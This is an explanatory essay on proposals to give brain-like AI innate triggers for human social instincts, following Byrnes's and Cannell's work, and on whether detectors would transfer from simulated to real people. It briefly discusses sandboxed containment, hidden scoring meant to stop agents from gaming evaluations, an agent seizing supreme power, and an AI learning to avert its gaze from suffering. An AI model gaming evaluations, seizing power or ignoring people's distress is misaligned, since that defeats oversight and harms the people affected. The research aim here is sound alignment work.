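# Innate perceptual triggers for social instincts in brain-like AI, and whether they fire on simulated and real people

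## Hardwired triggers, learned assessors and a simulated childhood

Brain-like AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would learn and make decisions by principles similar to those of the human brain. Some AI safety researchers propose giving it a version of human social instincts, so that it would come to care about people for roughly the reasons people care about one another. In this plan, built-in detectors respond to faces, voices and signs of distress, and their signals train the rest of the system as it grows up. One proposal has it grow up in a virtual world, among people or animals that exist only as generated images or sound. It is uncertain whether detectors that worked on simulated people would also work on real ones.

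An AI might spend the equivalent of twenty years in such a world and see thousands of its inhabitants cry. If its developers then connect it to a camera and a microphone, and a real person starts crying in front of it, the AI can probably tell what is happening, because it has a detailed model of what crying looks like and why people do it. But it could recognize the crying and still have no motive to respond. The motive would have to come from a built-in detector that reads the camera image directly, or from a predictor that learned in the simulation when such detectors fire. Either could fail on the new input while the other worked.

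### The two-subsystem picture

The distinction between these parts comes from a theory of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024; third preprint version, May 2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem (mainly cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum) starts out nearly blank and builds its knowledge from experience. The steering subsystem (hypothalamus and brainstem) consists of circuits specified by the genome. It issues rewards, sets off reflexes and sends training labels to the learning subsystem. Adam Marblestone, in the magazine Asterisk, explains the division of labor with squirrels. Their learning machinery has much the same structure as ours, but different steering circuits train it, so squirrels end up burying nuts while humans practice social deception.

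The steering subsystem needs its own senses. A newborn's cortex has not yet learned what a face is, and the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will later represent faces, so it cannot wire a reaction to those neurons. Marblestone points to the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Byrnes is less sure of the exact location and warns that some papers on the subject use methods he does not trust.

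An innate trigger is a built-in detector that reads raw sensory input and fires on a simple pattern. Byrnes has in mind arrangements of blobs and textures of motion, which are much simpler than the patterns a modern image classifier can recognize. He argues that nearly all animals have triggers for conspecifics, the members of their own species, because nearly all have inborn behaviors toward them, such as mating, fighting, huddling and looking after their young. In humans, the likely cues are faces, gait and the sound of a voice.

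Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". As supporting evidence, he cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if those regions contain special-purpose circuits and a general-purpose learner sits elsewhere. The support is weak, though, because the same regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might require many specialized cell types even if the theory is wrong. Byrnes regards the triggers, the trained predictors and the two-part division as solid, but his proposals for specific social instincts as much more speculative.

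### From a skittering spider to the word "spider"

Fear of spiders shows how the parts work together. Byrnes supposes that a brainstem circuit fires when something skitters across the field of view and makes the person jittery. The circuit is crude, since centipedes and harmless spiders set it off but an unusually shaped venomous spider that sits still does not.

Yet people also grow uneasy when someone tells them a spider is behind them. A hardwired visual circuit couldn't detect that spider, because it is out of sight. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that an animal with just this circuit would treat only visible spiders as bad. It would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine, and it could stop being afraid by closing its eyes.

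A learned assessor fills the gap. It is a trained predictor that maps the system's current thoughts to a steering signal. (Byrnes calls it a Thought Assessor or short-term predictor.) Its inputs are whatever shapes, words, places and memories are active in the learning subsystem at the moment. From these it predicts the signal the steering subsystem is about to send, in this case alarm. The steering subsystem then sends back the correct signal, called the ground truth, and the difference between the two adjusts the assessor. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the trigger rather than a person labeling the examples.

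In the simplest version, the assessor's guess is *p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the activity of input *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. If the ground-truth signal is *g*, each weight changes by *η*(*g* − *p*)*x*ᵢ, where *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose all weights start at zero, *η* is 0.25, and a spider runs across the kitchen floor while somebody shouts "spider". Three inputs are active (the shape, the word and the kitchen). The trigger sets *g* to 1 and the guess is 0, so each of the three weights rises to 0.25. The next morning, only the kitchen input is active. The guess is 0.25 and *g* is 0, so the kitchen's weight falls to about 0.19. It approaches zero as more mornings pass without a spider.

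The word "spider" is harder to account for. People mostly say it when no spider is in view, so if the trigger's silence always counted as a label of 0, the word would lose its tie to the jittery feeling, as the kitchen did. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem can instead use the assessor's guess as its own signal, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". The guess then produces the jittery feeling by itself. Because the guess and the label agree, there is no error, and the weight does not change. Whether a learned tie lasts therefore depends on when silence counts as a correction, which will matter a good deal for an AI that leaves the world in which it formed its ties.

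Byrnes expects the brain to have many such assessors, perhaps thousands, each predicting its own signal, such as goosebumps, tears or flight. Marblestone finds a parallel in the fruit fly, where about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to separate compartments of the center for associative learning. This suggests that brains with many parallel teaching signals evolved long ago, though learning in flies is very different from compassion. For social instincts, the trigger is a face or a cry instead of a spider, and an assessor learns to respond to the thought of an absent person.

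### Why build in instincts, and why simulate the childhood

Byrnes wants to reconstruct these circuits because somebody may build an AI that works by similar algorithms, and people will then want it to care about their welfare for its own sake. Nobody knows how to write that concern down as a rule, since the concepts in a learned model of the world carry no labels that a rule could refer to. Humans, however, are learning systems that sometimes develop it. The "social-instinct" route to safe AI would copy how this happens. Researchers would find out how the circuits behind compassion work, leave out spite if possible, build the result into the AI, and let it learn the rest from experience. Experience alone would not be enough, since wolves and chimpanzees raised in affectionate homes still grow up to behave like wolves and chimpanzees.

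The plan depends on general AI converging on something like the brain's design. Large language models learn differently, and Marblestone grants that if they are enough to reach general AI, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

If someone builds such an AI, it will need a childhood, and one practical reason to simulate that childhood is speed. An AI that ran at a thousand times human pace could go through twenty years of experience in about a week, but only if its companions kept up. Human parents and playmates talk in real time, so a few thousand hours of conversation with them would take months.

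Jake Cannell (2022) makes the fullest safety argument for simulation in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He points out that engineers already test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation, and he considers powerful AI more dangerous than either. His "simboxes" are closed virtual worlds, usually with magic in place of technology, whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer. Panels of human judges would score how altruistically each agent behaves. The agents would never learn of the scores, so they could not change their behavior to improve them. In one of the hardest tests, an agent that has won supreme power would have to choose between keeping it and giving up its own life to resurrect everyone else.

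Developers could also change one circuit, restart the simulated childhood, and compare the results across many worlds in parallel, which they couldn't do with a human family. Cannell thinks the sandbox could require as little as one extra training run, because developers would do their many exploratory runs inside it and then a final run outside it.

The simulated worlds Cannell describes range from a text adventure, which would give a face detector no images to process, to something like the blocky game Minecraft, to worlds that look real. He remarks that an agent from a cartoon world would have little reason to think our world is real, since ours would look oddly rendered to it. Cannell finds this reassuring because such an agent is easier to contain, but it is a reason to worry if the agent's concern for people depends on recognizing them.

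### Three questions and two kinds of error

The example of the crying person contains three questions that are easy to run together:

- Does a trigger tuned on real people fire on rendered ones?
- Does a trigger tuned on rendered people fire on real ones?
- What does a learned assessor keep of the trigger that taught it?

An innate trigger does not learn, so its designers have to tune it before the AI's life begins, most likely by testing settings on pictures and recordings. If they copy the human face detector or fit one to photographs, it has to fire on rendered people too. Otherwise the assessors get no labels during the simulated childhood and learn nothing from it. Designers who fit the trigger to the simulation's own characters avoid that problem, but they find out only at release whether it responds to faces or to some quirk of the graphics, such as unnaturally smooth skin. Successful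 transfer from real people to simulated ones is therefore poor evidence that transfer in the other direction will work, and vice versa.

A learned assessor might keep responding to people after the hardwired trigger stops firing, just as the word "spider" alarms people when no spider is in view. Or the AI might gradually unlearn the response once the trigger no longer reinforces it. This matters most if the same AI moves from the simulation to the real world, because it brings its assessors with it. In Cannell's scheme, most agents live and die inside the sandbox, and developers carry over the design and train it afresh outside. The new AI has no attachments from the simulation to keep, so its triggers have to work on real people from the start.

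A trigger can miss a real person, or it can give a false alarm by firing when no person is present. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes applies the same two errors to sympathy as a whole, with indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of a miss and strong concern for teddy bears as an example of a false alarm. Loosening a trigger reduces misses but increases false alarms. An AI that worries about toys wastes effort and may sometimes put a toy's supposed interests ahead of a person's. Misses are more serious, because an AI that feels nothing at the sight of people lacks the safeguard that the triggers were meant to provide. Most designers would presumably accept many false alarms to reduce misses.

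By these definitions, a trigger gives a false alarm when it fires on a rendered child, and a simulated upbringing depends on such false alarms. The same tendency to respond to simulated people could later leave the AI attached to characters in video games.

Concern can also lapse when the trigger works correctly. Byrnes lists several other causes, including seeing the sufferer as an enemy and not paying attention. Inattention is a particular problem because sympathy makes another's suffering unpleasant and looking away brings relief, so an AI could learn to point its camera elsewhere even if its detectors worked perfectly.

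Nobody has built an AI of this kind, so all the evidence is indirect. Experiments on how people and animals react to rendered beings bear on whether a trigger tuned on real people would fire in a simulation. Engineers have tested the reverse case by training detectors on synthetic people and running them on photographs of real ones. Neural recordings can show whether the brain has fast, crude responses to faces and cries. The best available evidence on what a learner keeps from its first teacher comes from rearing experiments with newborn animals, studies of infants, and small computer models in which a built-in detector supplies the labels.

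## Theory: how a crude detector gives meaning to learned concepts

A learned model of the world contains many concepts but no labels for them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes pictures it as an enormous list of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Some combination of those patterns represents a person in pain. The steering circuits that could make that thought unpleasant receive signals from the cortex, but nothing in those signals marks them as being about pain or people. Something has to connect the unlabeled concept to the circuit that should react to it, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem.

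*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), part 13 of his online series on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the example of a listener who feels hurt when an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. To understand the remark, the listener needed concepts of Rita, politics, grammar and how people hint at things. He learned all of these after birth, so the genome can't have wired them to a circuit for hurt feelings. Saying that the brain learns the connection helps only if one can also say what supplies the correct answers while it learns.

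Artificial networks raise the same problem. Suppose engineers start a twelve-layer image network from random weights and train it without labels. In a comment under his post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward), Byrnes asks how anyone could then tell from the activity in layer ten whether a picture shows a person. Some neurons there may well respond to people, but nobody can know in advance which ones. Labeled pictures would solve the problem, and in his theory the innate triggers supply the labels.

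All this assumes that the cortex starts out nearly blank. Byrnes admits that a skeptic could treat the difficulty as a reason to reject that assumption. If the cortex came with a region reserved for thoughts about people, the genome could simply specify a connection to it.

### Can the genome find a concept?

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) drew a broad conclusion from the same difficulty. He imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees. They expect it to form a concept of a tree much like ours, so they plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. But before training starts, they can't write a program that will find the tree concept inside the trained network. Turner argues that the genome is in the same position with respect to the brain, so it cannot specify a circuit that fires only when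 a person thinks about death.

He lists many other thoughts that the genome can't detect directly, including thoughts about one's family, seeking power, cheating on a partner, and whether somebody has higher status. He also includes the difference between reality and a simulation or a fictional world. If he is right about this, people have no inborn switch that turns off sympathy for characters who don't exist.

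Turner makes an exception for raw sensory input. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so the genome could wire them to a cute-face detector that triggers a reward. Byrnes starts from just this kind of innate trigger.

A circuit could find a learned concept by its location if the concept always formed in roughly the same place. Edge detectors form in one part of the visual cortex and shape detectors form beyond them, so perhaps the concept of a person reliably forms at some fixed distance from both. Turner answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so such a circuit would find the wrong thing in their brains. Yet blind people care about others, so the circuit can't be an important cause of caring. This argument works well against a fixed location but, as Turner grants, does not exclude other ways of finding a concept.

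Turner put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old criticism of the theory of instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated pecking in chicks as innate, but Lehrman objected that Kuo had already traced it to movements the embryo makes in the egg. This seems a poor reason to lower the estimate. If the lesson is that supposedly innate behavior often has a developmental history, it counts just as much against the hardwired face detector that Turner accepts.

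A later reviewer of the essay objected that a large set of control circuits evolved before the cortex. The newer areas learn partly by predicting signals from the body, which the older circuits regulate, so their concepts are tied to those circuits from the start. For example, just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old chemical fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he asked what evidence shows that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The example shows that learned concepts become tied to old circuits, but it doesn't explain how the right ones do.

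Twin studies raise another doubt, because they suggest that values and biases are partly heritable. But genes can change how fast or how well a brain region learns without specifying what it learns. Mathematical ability is heritable too, for example, and few people would infer that the genome contains a circuit for algebra.

The genome could also get around the problem by using examples instead of an address to identify a concept. It could store a handful of compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, connect a circuit to whichever neurons responded to them most strongly. A hardwired detector does something similar but needs much less genetic information, because it picks examples out of the animal's own experience instead of storing pictures. Byrnes and Cannell both build on this idea, in somewhat different ways.

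### From a face to a thought about a person

In Byrnes's account, the detectors for faces, gait, voices, touch and smell all activate a single signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. His best guess is that the flag is a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because many cell groups there take part in social behavior, but he claims no special insight into the location. He suggests looking for it by first finding one of the detectors, such as the one for faces, then tracing where its output goes and studying each destination in turn.

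The flag is also the ground-truth signal for a learned assessor. A child hears footsteps on the stairs, and a few seconds later a parent's face appears and turns the flag on. After enough repetitions, the footsteps, the parent's name and the thought of the parent all predict the flag. As with the word "spider", the prediction can then turn the flag on with nobody in view.

The result is a detector for thoughts about people, which Turner thought the genome could not specify. The genome doesn't have to locate the concept. It specifies a crude detector that supplies training labels and the connection that carries the assessor's output back, and each brain learns the rest. The case of people born blind is also less of a problem here, since voices and touch could supply the labels that faces do not.

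What the assessor learns depends on what the person is thinking about when the label arrives. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If learning simply tied the alarm to whatever was active in the cortex, this person would learn to fear Taylor Swift. He argues that the steering subsystem prevents this by controlling attention. The same detector that raises the alarm turns the eyes and head toward the spider and forces the cortex to process what the eyes are seeing, so the daydream stops and the assessor learns about the spider instead.

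The steering subsystem also controls the speed of learning. In Byrnes's simplified example, an assessor for things seen learns only while the person is attending to what is in view. We can add this to the update rule from the spider example by writing the change in each weight as *ηa*(*g* − *p*)*x*ᵢ, where *a* is 1 during attention to the outside world and 0 during imagination or memory. When *a* is 0, the assessor still produces its guess, so the thought of a spider can still cause alarm, but the weights do not change. Repeatedly imagining a friend in an empty room therefore would not teach the assessor that the friend is not a person.

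Byrnes doesn't know how the brain does this. The error signal might drop to zero, a separate chemical signal (perhaps acetylcholine) might set the learning rate, or the cortex might be less active when further from the senses. His claims about attention are newer than those about detectors and assessors, but he feels fairly good about them.

### Reading another person's feelings

The flag only indicates that the thought is about a person. For compassion, the steering subsystem must also detect that the person is suffering, and it can represent very few concepts. If someone imagines Zoe looking at a saxophone, the hypothalamus cannot use this information, because it has no concept of saxophones. But it does have signals for arousal, pain, body temperature and goosebumps. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what the person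 sees or thinks.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, which gives an older sketch, uses the example of a punch in the stomach. A learned assessor has been trained by experience to link the thought "my stomach is getting punched" with cringing. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same concepts, so the assessor produces a weaker cringe signal. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", which lasts a fraction of a second and needn't involve any effort to take the other person's perspective.

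The steering subsystem still needs to distinguish another person's pain from the observer's own. In the newer version, the conspecific flag solves this problem. When the flag goes on, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body. The concepts of feelings in the cortex can then match the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active, and an assessor that learned from the observer's own stress responds to hers.

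A second assessor predicts the same bodily reaction from visual concepts. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, this assessor learns that her arrival means trouble and predicts stress even when she walks in smiling. The assessor for feelings has learned only that the feeling of stress goes with actual stress, so it doesn't predict stress unless Zoe herself seems stressed. The steering subsystem gets both signals and can distinguish how the situation feels to the observer from how Zoe seems to feel.

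Byrnes then adds a circuit that turns the readout into a motive. He draws it as a diagram, but it amounts roughly to a product:

reward ≈ *c* × *f* × *a* × *v*

Here *c* is the conspecific flag (1 or 0), and *v* is the pleasure or displeasure that the other person seems to feel. The factor *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* (not the attention switch above) is the observer's momentary arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A friend's suffering therefore gives a negative reward (compassion), and an enemy's gives a positive one (spite). Byrnes thinks the real interaction with arousal is more complicated than multiplication. But if neither the detectors nor the assessor turns the flag on, the reward is zero, however well the observer understands that somebody is in pain.

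The choice of detectors can also affect which social motives develop. Byrnes thinks there is an innate detector for eye contact, which fires when another person is looking at the observer and so is probably thinking about the observer. A circuit that is active mainly at such moments will reward being liked more than it rewards other people's happiness in general. He imagines a woman named Phoebe who barely reacts to people at the edge of her view or to distant voices but reacts strongly when somebody looks her in the eye. He expects her to strongly want admiration and feel comparatively little compassion. By the same reasoning, an AI whose detector worked only on faces turned toward the camera might want approval more than it wanted people to be well.

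The evidence for the readout is thin. Byrnes's reasons are that it matches his own experience, that such signals would arise automatically if the rest of his model is right, and that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. The appeal to experience is awkward, because he warns elsewhere that people are bad at noticing shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second. There may also be ways to build these instincts that he hasn't thought of. He also cites experiments by Bartal and colleagues (2014), in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly toward. As he points out, a simpler explanation is that a happy rat might squeak in a certain way, and other rats might find the sound rewarding in itself. An innate trigger that leads directly to reward would then be enough to explain the helping, even if the helper doesn't register what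 the other rat feels.

### A gosling and its mother

Filial imprinting is the clearest example of the division of labor between detector and assessor. A newly hatched bird attaches itself to an object and follows it around. Goslings imprint on something they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, nearly always their mother. If she is absent, they will accept other animals, boots or boxes.

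Byrnes proposes that the gosling's brain contains an assessor reserved for "mommy", with inputs mainly from vision. During the three-hour critical period, a simple detector in the optic tectum (the bird's version of the superior colliculus) looks for anything roughly mother-like. When it fires, it sends a ground-truth signal that trains the assessor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. After the critical period, the steering subsystem always sends an error of zero, so the assessor never changes again. The genome specifies the assessor's output line in advance, so hardwired circuits can use the output to reward the gosling for staying near its mother and looking at her.

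Under the update rule, the assessor can become more discriminating than the detector that trained it. Suppose the detector fires on any large moving thing, and the mother has three visible features: a large moving body, gray feathers, and an orange bill. The three inputs are always active together, so their weights rise together until each is about 0.33 and the total is 1. If a large cardboard box later slides past, the detector would fire as strongly as it does for the mother, but the assessor would output only about 0.33 because the box lacks the feathers and the bill.

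This improvement depends on what the gosling saw. If a farmer's leather boot also walked past repeatedly during the critical period, the weights would settle at 0.6 for "large and moving", 0.2 each for feathers and bill, and 0.4 for leather. The mother and the boot would both score 1, and the unfamiliar box would now score 0.6. The learner learns a precise concept from a crude detector only if nearly everything that triggers the detector during the critical period is the right kind of thing.

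Freezing the assessor protects it from the detector's later mistakes but makes early mistakes permanent. That tradeoff is reasonable for a goose, whose mother looks much the same from week to week. Byrnes presents the sketch as practice in thinking about such algorithms, not as a central example of a social instinct. He finds it plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct. Later, detailed rearing experiments with chicks are a better guide to what the detector responds to and how far the attachment can change.

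He also sketches a case in which the detector still sets the default reaction after learning. Small children are often afraid of unfamiliar adults. He suggests that hardwired detectors register an adult and cause fear unless the learned assessors predict safety and comfort. If the stranger stays for a while and plays, and nothing bad happens, the steering subsystem reduces the fear response and the assessors learn to predict that. On the next visit, the detector still registers an adult, but the learned prediction overrides the fear. Byrnes doesn't feel strongly that this happens in humans either.

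### Cannell's proxy matching

Cannell arrives at a similar mechanism from a different starting point. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, the essay that proposes the simulated sandboxes, he argues that any AI that grows up among other agents and has to predict them will form models of their goals. The hard part, in his view, is finding those models among billions of neurons and connecting them to the AI's own motives.

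He thinks this problem arose every time evolution added a learning system to an older, hardwired brain, and that the general solution was "correlation-guided proxy matching". The old brain contains a simple innate circuit, the proxy, which computes a rough version of some concept. The new brain starts out random and learns better and better concepts from experience. Early in that process, one of its circuits will compute something about as crude as the proxy, and the two will tend to fire at the same times. The old brain uses this correlation to find the learned circuit and connect to it. From then on, the old brain benefits as the learned circuit improves.

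So the genome only has to describe a concept's early, simple form, rather than its mature one, well enough to distinguish it from the other candidates present at that stage. Cannell thinks this explains why the human brainstem still does its own processing of sights and sounds, even though people rely on the cortex for nearly all of their perception.

His main example in the exchange with Byrnes is sexual attraction. He doubts that a primitive visual structure could compute the symmetry, proportions and many other features involved in judging a body. But a few simple detectors for humanlike shapes and symmetry could find the right region of the visual cortex during a critical period. As evidence, he points to birds that imprint sexually on the wrong species. A bird raised among another species would make this mistake if it had only a crude innate proxy for a mate rather than a complete picture.

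Cannell suggests a shortcut for AI that evolution never had. He thinks it would be too complex to copy all the cues humans use to recognize emotion, such as facial expressions and tone of voice. Developers could instead raise some initial agents in a simulated world and use debugging tools to find the circuits that represent what other agents want. They could then shrink these circuits and install them in the next generation as the proxy. A new agent's own concepts would form in different places, but they would fire at the same times as the installed circuit, and this correlation would reveal them.

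The agent would begin with selfish motives, mainly curiosity and a drive to increase its own influence over the future, because it needs some reason to explore before it has a good model of others. After the match, concern for the welfare of others would gradually take control. Cannell admits this transition is tricky to balance. The shortcut is also problematic because it requires tools that can reliably find a circuit for "what others want" inside a trained network, and developers with such tools might be able to make the connection directly in every agent and skip the proxy.

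### The colliculus, the amygdala and the handover

In the comments under *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Byrnes and Cannell worked out how close their views were. Cannell at first thought the superior colliculus mainly aimed the eyes. Byrnes replied that research on it focuses mostly on eye movements because they are easy to study and medically relevant. He thinks the colliculus also contains crude detectors for many things, including faces. Following the developmental psychologist Mark Johnson, he says the face detector responds to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle.

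Cannell then objected that such a structure couldn't recognize anything as complicated as an attractive body unless it took its input from the higher visual cortex, in which case the symbol grounding problem would return. The disagreement disappeared once Byrnes explained that he put only the proxy in the colliculus and the match somewhere else:

1. The colliculus calculates whether the visual input fits the proxy, without relying on the cortex.
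2. That result travels, indirectly, to part of the amygdala, where it serves as the ground truth.
3. The amygdala trains a model that predicts the result from high-level visual concepts in the cortex.
4. Both the proxy's signal and the model's signal go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where they can set off the same innate reactions.
5. Optionally, the model stops learning after a critical period.
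6. Optionally, the proxy's influence on the reactions shrinks with age while the model's influence grows.

Cannell agreed with most of this but asked why the proxy shouldn't also be in the amygdala. Byrnes answered that visual signals reach the amygdala only after at least one stage of locally random mixing. A learning system can cope with the mixing because it learns what each input means, but a hardwired detector has no adjustable parts, so it works only if each input means the same thing in every brain. He added that the colliculus is distantly related to a circuit that makes very simple animals swim away when a shadow falls on them, so its original function was probably to produce hardwired reactions to visual patterns.

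They differed more over the handover in the last item of the list. Byrnes calls it optional, and his sketches include a detector that keeps operating for life. Cannell thinks the learned model has to replace the proxy almost completely, since the model should be better in every respect and adults would otherwise keep making a newborn's mistakes. One could write the strength of the reaction as (1 − *λ*) × proxy + *λ* × model, with *λ* rising from 0 toward 1 as the animal matures. With *λ* close to 1, the reaction hardly depends on the old detector. With *λ* at 0.5, the reaction loses half its strength if the detector stops responding, even if the learned model works perfectly.

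Both accounts depend on a normal upbringing. Cannell is more explicit, saying that the match must happen within a critical period, and can happen only if early experience stays close to what was typical during evolution. In Byrnes's account, imprinting depends on a normal upbringing because the assessor freezes. An assessor that never froze could recover from a strange childhood, but it could also lose what it had learned in a normal one.

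Cannell also raised the most important technical doubt about the scheme. He imagines training a cat recognizer on pictures labeled by a bad cat detector, where 20% of the pictures show cats. Suppose the detector fires on 80% of the cats and 10% of everything else. In a hundred pictures, it will label 16 cats correctly and 8 other things wrongly, so a third of its positive labels are false. If the errors are random, a learner can still learn what the cats have in common. But if the detector always fires on furry cushions, the learner will classify them as cats too, and more data won't correct the error.

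Cannell's remedy is to combine the labels with the cortex's general model of the world. The learner would look for things that set off the proxy and also closely resemble the examples from the critical period. Later it could reject a stuffed animal that would have fooled the proxy, because the toy is too unlike anything it has learned to count as a cat. This would make the assessor more accurate in familiar surroundings, but it could also make it reject a real cat that looked unlike those early examples. Byrnes and Cannell have also discussed how a proxy could work at all once the AI leaves its simulated world.

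A more basic objection is that an infant might not need the triggers. Cannell thinks the value of information explains nearly everything about what people choose to look at or listen to. On this view, babies attend to speech because it is the richest learnable sound around them, and they hear an enormous amount of it. Byrnes replies that pebbles and ants also contain inexhaustible detail, and that an infant can't know which kind of detail will reward years of study until it has done the studying. He thinks some simple calculation in the brainstem favors human voices, and that it may be weak in otherwise intelligent children who pay unusually little attention to speech and learn to talk late.

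Neither Byrnes nor Cannell had settled the matter with data. Byrnes said he hadn't reviewed the research on infants' attention to speech, and Cannell allowed that there may be some inborn bias toward it. For giving an AI social instincts, Byrnes's position seems stronger. Curiosity might lead an AI to study people closely, but it would not supply the label that connects compassion to what the AI learns.

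### Building the triggers for an AI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes proposes building the conspecific detectors with conventional machine learning. Engineers would train classifiers to recognize human faces, speech and so on, and use their outputs as the AI's innate triggers. These classifiers could be far more accurate than anything in the brainstem, and Byrnes is confident that adequate ones for the sound of human speech already exist.

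Human triggers seem to respond to appealing animals as well as to people. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI's detectors to people only. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he notes that people mostly do when it requires no sacrifice. That condition often isn't met, since much of what people do to animals is cheaper or more convenient than the alternatives. A sharp boundary around humans also leaves less room for error, because every adjustment that makes a detector ignore chimpanzees and dolls could make it miss some people whose faces are injured, covered or badly lit.

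The plan requires the AI to detect people and also to recognize what they feel, which is harder. Byrnes considers three ways to ground its concepts of emotion. The AI could have humanlike emotions itself and apply them to others, as in his theory of the brain. Programmers could build the concepts by hand, but he suspects this is incoherent, because most of the work is relating an emotion to sights, sounds and situations, and the AI has to learn those relations. Or the AI could form its own concepts of emotions by watching many videos of people, and the programmers could then find and label those concepts.

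He leans toward the last of these, which relies on an ability that engineers have and the genome lacks. Turner's engineers can't locate the tree concept before training, but they can search for it afterward. Finding it is still hard, and the AI's concepts may keep changing after someone labels them. Byrnes says he needs to think more about how the AI should update the reactions it has tied to those labels.

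To make the AI apply these concepts to people, he would copy the brain by turning the AI's attention to a person whenever the detectors fired and making attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself. He can't think of another plausible way. The AI would get its early experience from online video and from conversations with live humans. Video could teach it to be pleased when people are happy, but it would need real conversations to learn to want their approval, since a person in a recording can't react to it. Developers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval counts, which parents can't do for their teenagers.

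In this upbringing, unlike Cannell's, the AI would see real people from the start, though only on a screen, instead of seeing only rendered faces throughout its childhood. Its triggers would still have to work despite compression, odd camera angles and the many animated characters in online video. But the AI could not interact with the people in recordings, and the chance to try out behavior on others is one of the main attractions of a simulated world.

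Byrnes acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete. Each way of grounding emotions would benefit from a detailed account of how human emotions and moods work, but he knows of no such account and no quick way to get one. He says he has no great plan for controlling the motivations of a brain-like AI, only sketchy ideas that could probably work for some goals. The classifiers may well be the part engineers could build soonest.

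## Theory: what survives the move from simulated to real people

Engineers can already build software that detects faces and speech, but the proxy in Cannell's plan, a crude innate circuit that picks out the matching learned concept, is a harder problem. Even if the sandbox results look good, developers still have to train the AI again in the real world, so the proxy has to work there too. Byrnes asked Cannell whether anyone could write the code for it today, walk around town with it, and see what it output in different situations. If not, he wanted to know why not, and what research would make it possible. He thought arguing about whether the proxy should track human happiness or human power over the future was beside the point until somebody could say how to calculate it.

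### A walk around town

Cannell saw two possible paths, which developers could combine. One is to reverse-engineer the brain's system for empathy. He thinks the older parts of the brain produce involuntary signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, tone of voice, blink rate and changes in pupil size. They also contain detectors for the same signs in other people, so one person's older brain can signal to another's without words. He thinks this signaling evolved first among close kin, as when a mother responds to an infant's needs, and later spread to other relationships. The other is his shortcut, which is to cut a circuit for "what others want" out of a trained agent and install it in the next one.

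He added that neuroscientists could scan the brains of people imagining emotional scenes, and might already be doing so. Byrnes replied that the two of them mostly agreed.

That agreement seems a little premature, because neither approach has yet produced code that could be tested on people around town. A scan shows what happens in the brain of someone who has already recognized that another person is sad, but not which calculation on the light entering the eye would pick out the sad people in a street. Signs as fine as pupil size are also hard to detect in both simulated and real settings. The characters in a blocky game may have no pupils, and a camera across the road can't make out real ones.

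The extracted circuit has a different problem, because a circuit deep inside a trained network takes its input from features that network learned, and a new agent that starts from random weights doesn't have them. Developers would have to copy every stage between the camera and the circuit, and all of those stages were trained on the simulation's images. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell remarks that an agent raised in a cartoon world "would only be able to see a cartoon reality", since its senses and thoughts would suit the world it grew up in. A circuit extracted from that agent would have the same limitation. Developers could instead extract the circuit from an agent that had watched real video, but that agent would know far more about our world than the sandbox is supposed to allow.

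Cannell also allows a full transfer from simulation to the real world for agents whose expected value is high enough compared with the risk, and he notes that reusing what they learned could make the final training run cheaper. Such an agent's triggers and everything it has learned would be exposed to unfamiliar input at the same time.

Part of Byrnes's question has become easier to test, because a face detector can now run on a phone. On a shopping street, it would probably fire on the posters at the bus stop and the television in a shop window, but miss a man bent over his phone and a woman in a motorcycle helmet. This would test whether the code finds people, but leave open whether any code could determine how they are doing.

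### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows what could happen to an AI's concern after the AI leaves the simulation. Suppose a trigger scores everything in view and fires when the score is above 1.5. Scores vary from one view to the next along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for objects and 3 for rendered people. The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations from both averages, so the trigger fires on 93% of rendered people and 7% of objects.

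Real people look somewhat different from the characters the engineers tuned the trigger for, so they will probably score lower. Hits fall to 69% if their average score is 2, and to 31% if it is 1.

If real objects score the same as simulated ones, the false alarm rate stays at 7%, but false alarms make up a larger share of the trigger's firings. Suppose one view in ten is of a person. In the simulation, a thousand views give 93 hits and 60 false alarms. With real people whose scores average 1, a thousand views give 31 hits and the same 60 false alarms, so the trigger fires about twice as often at objects as at people.

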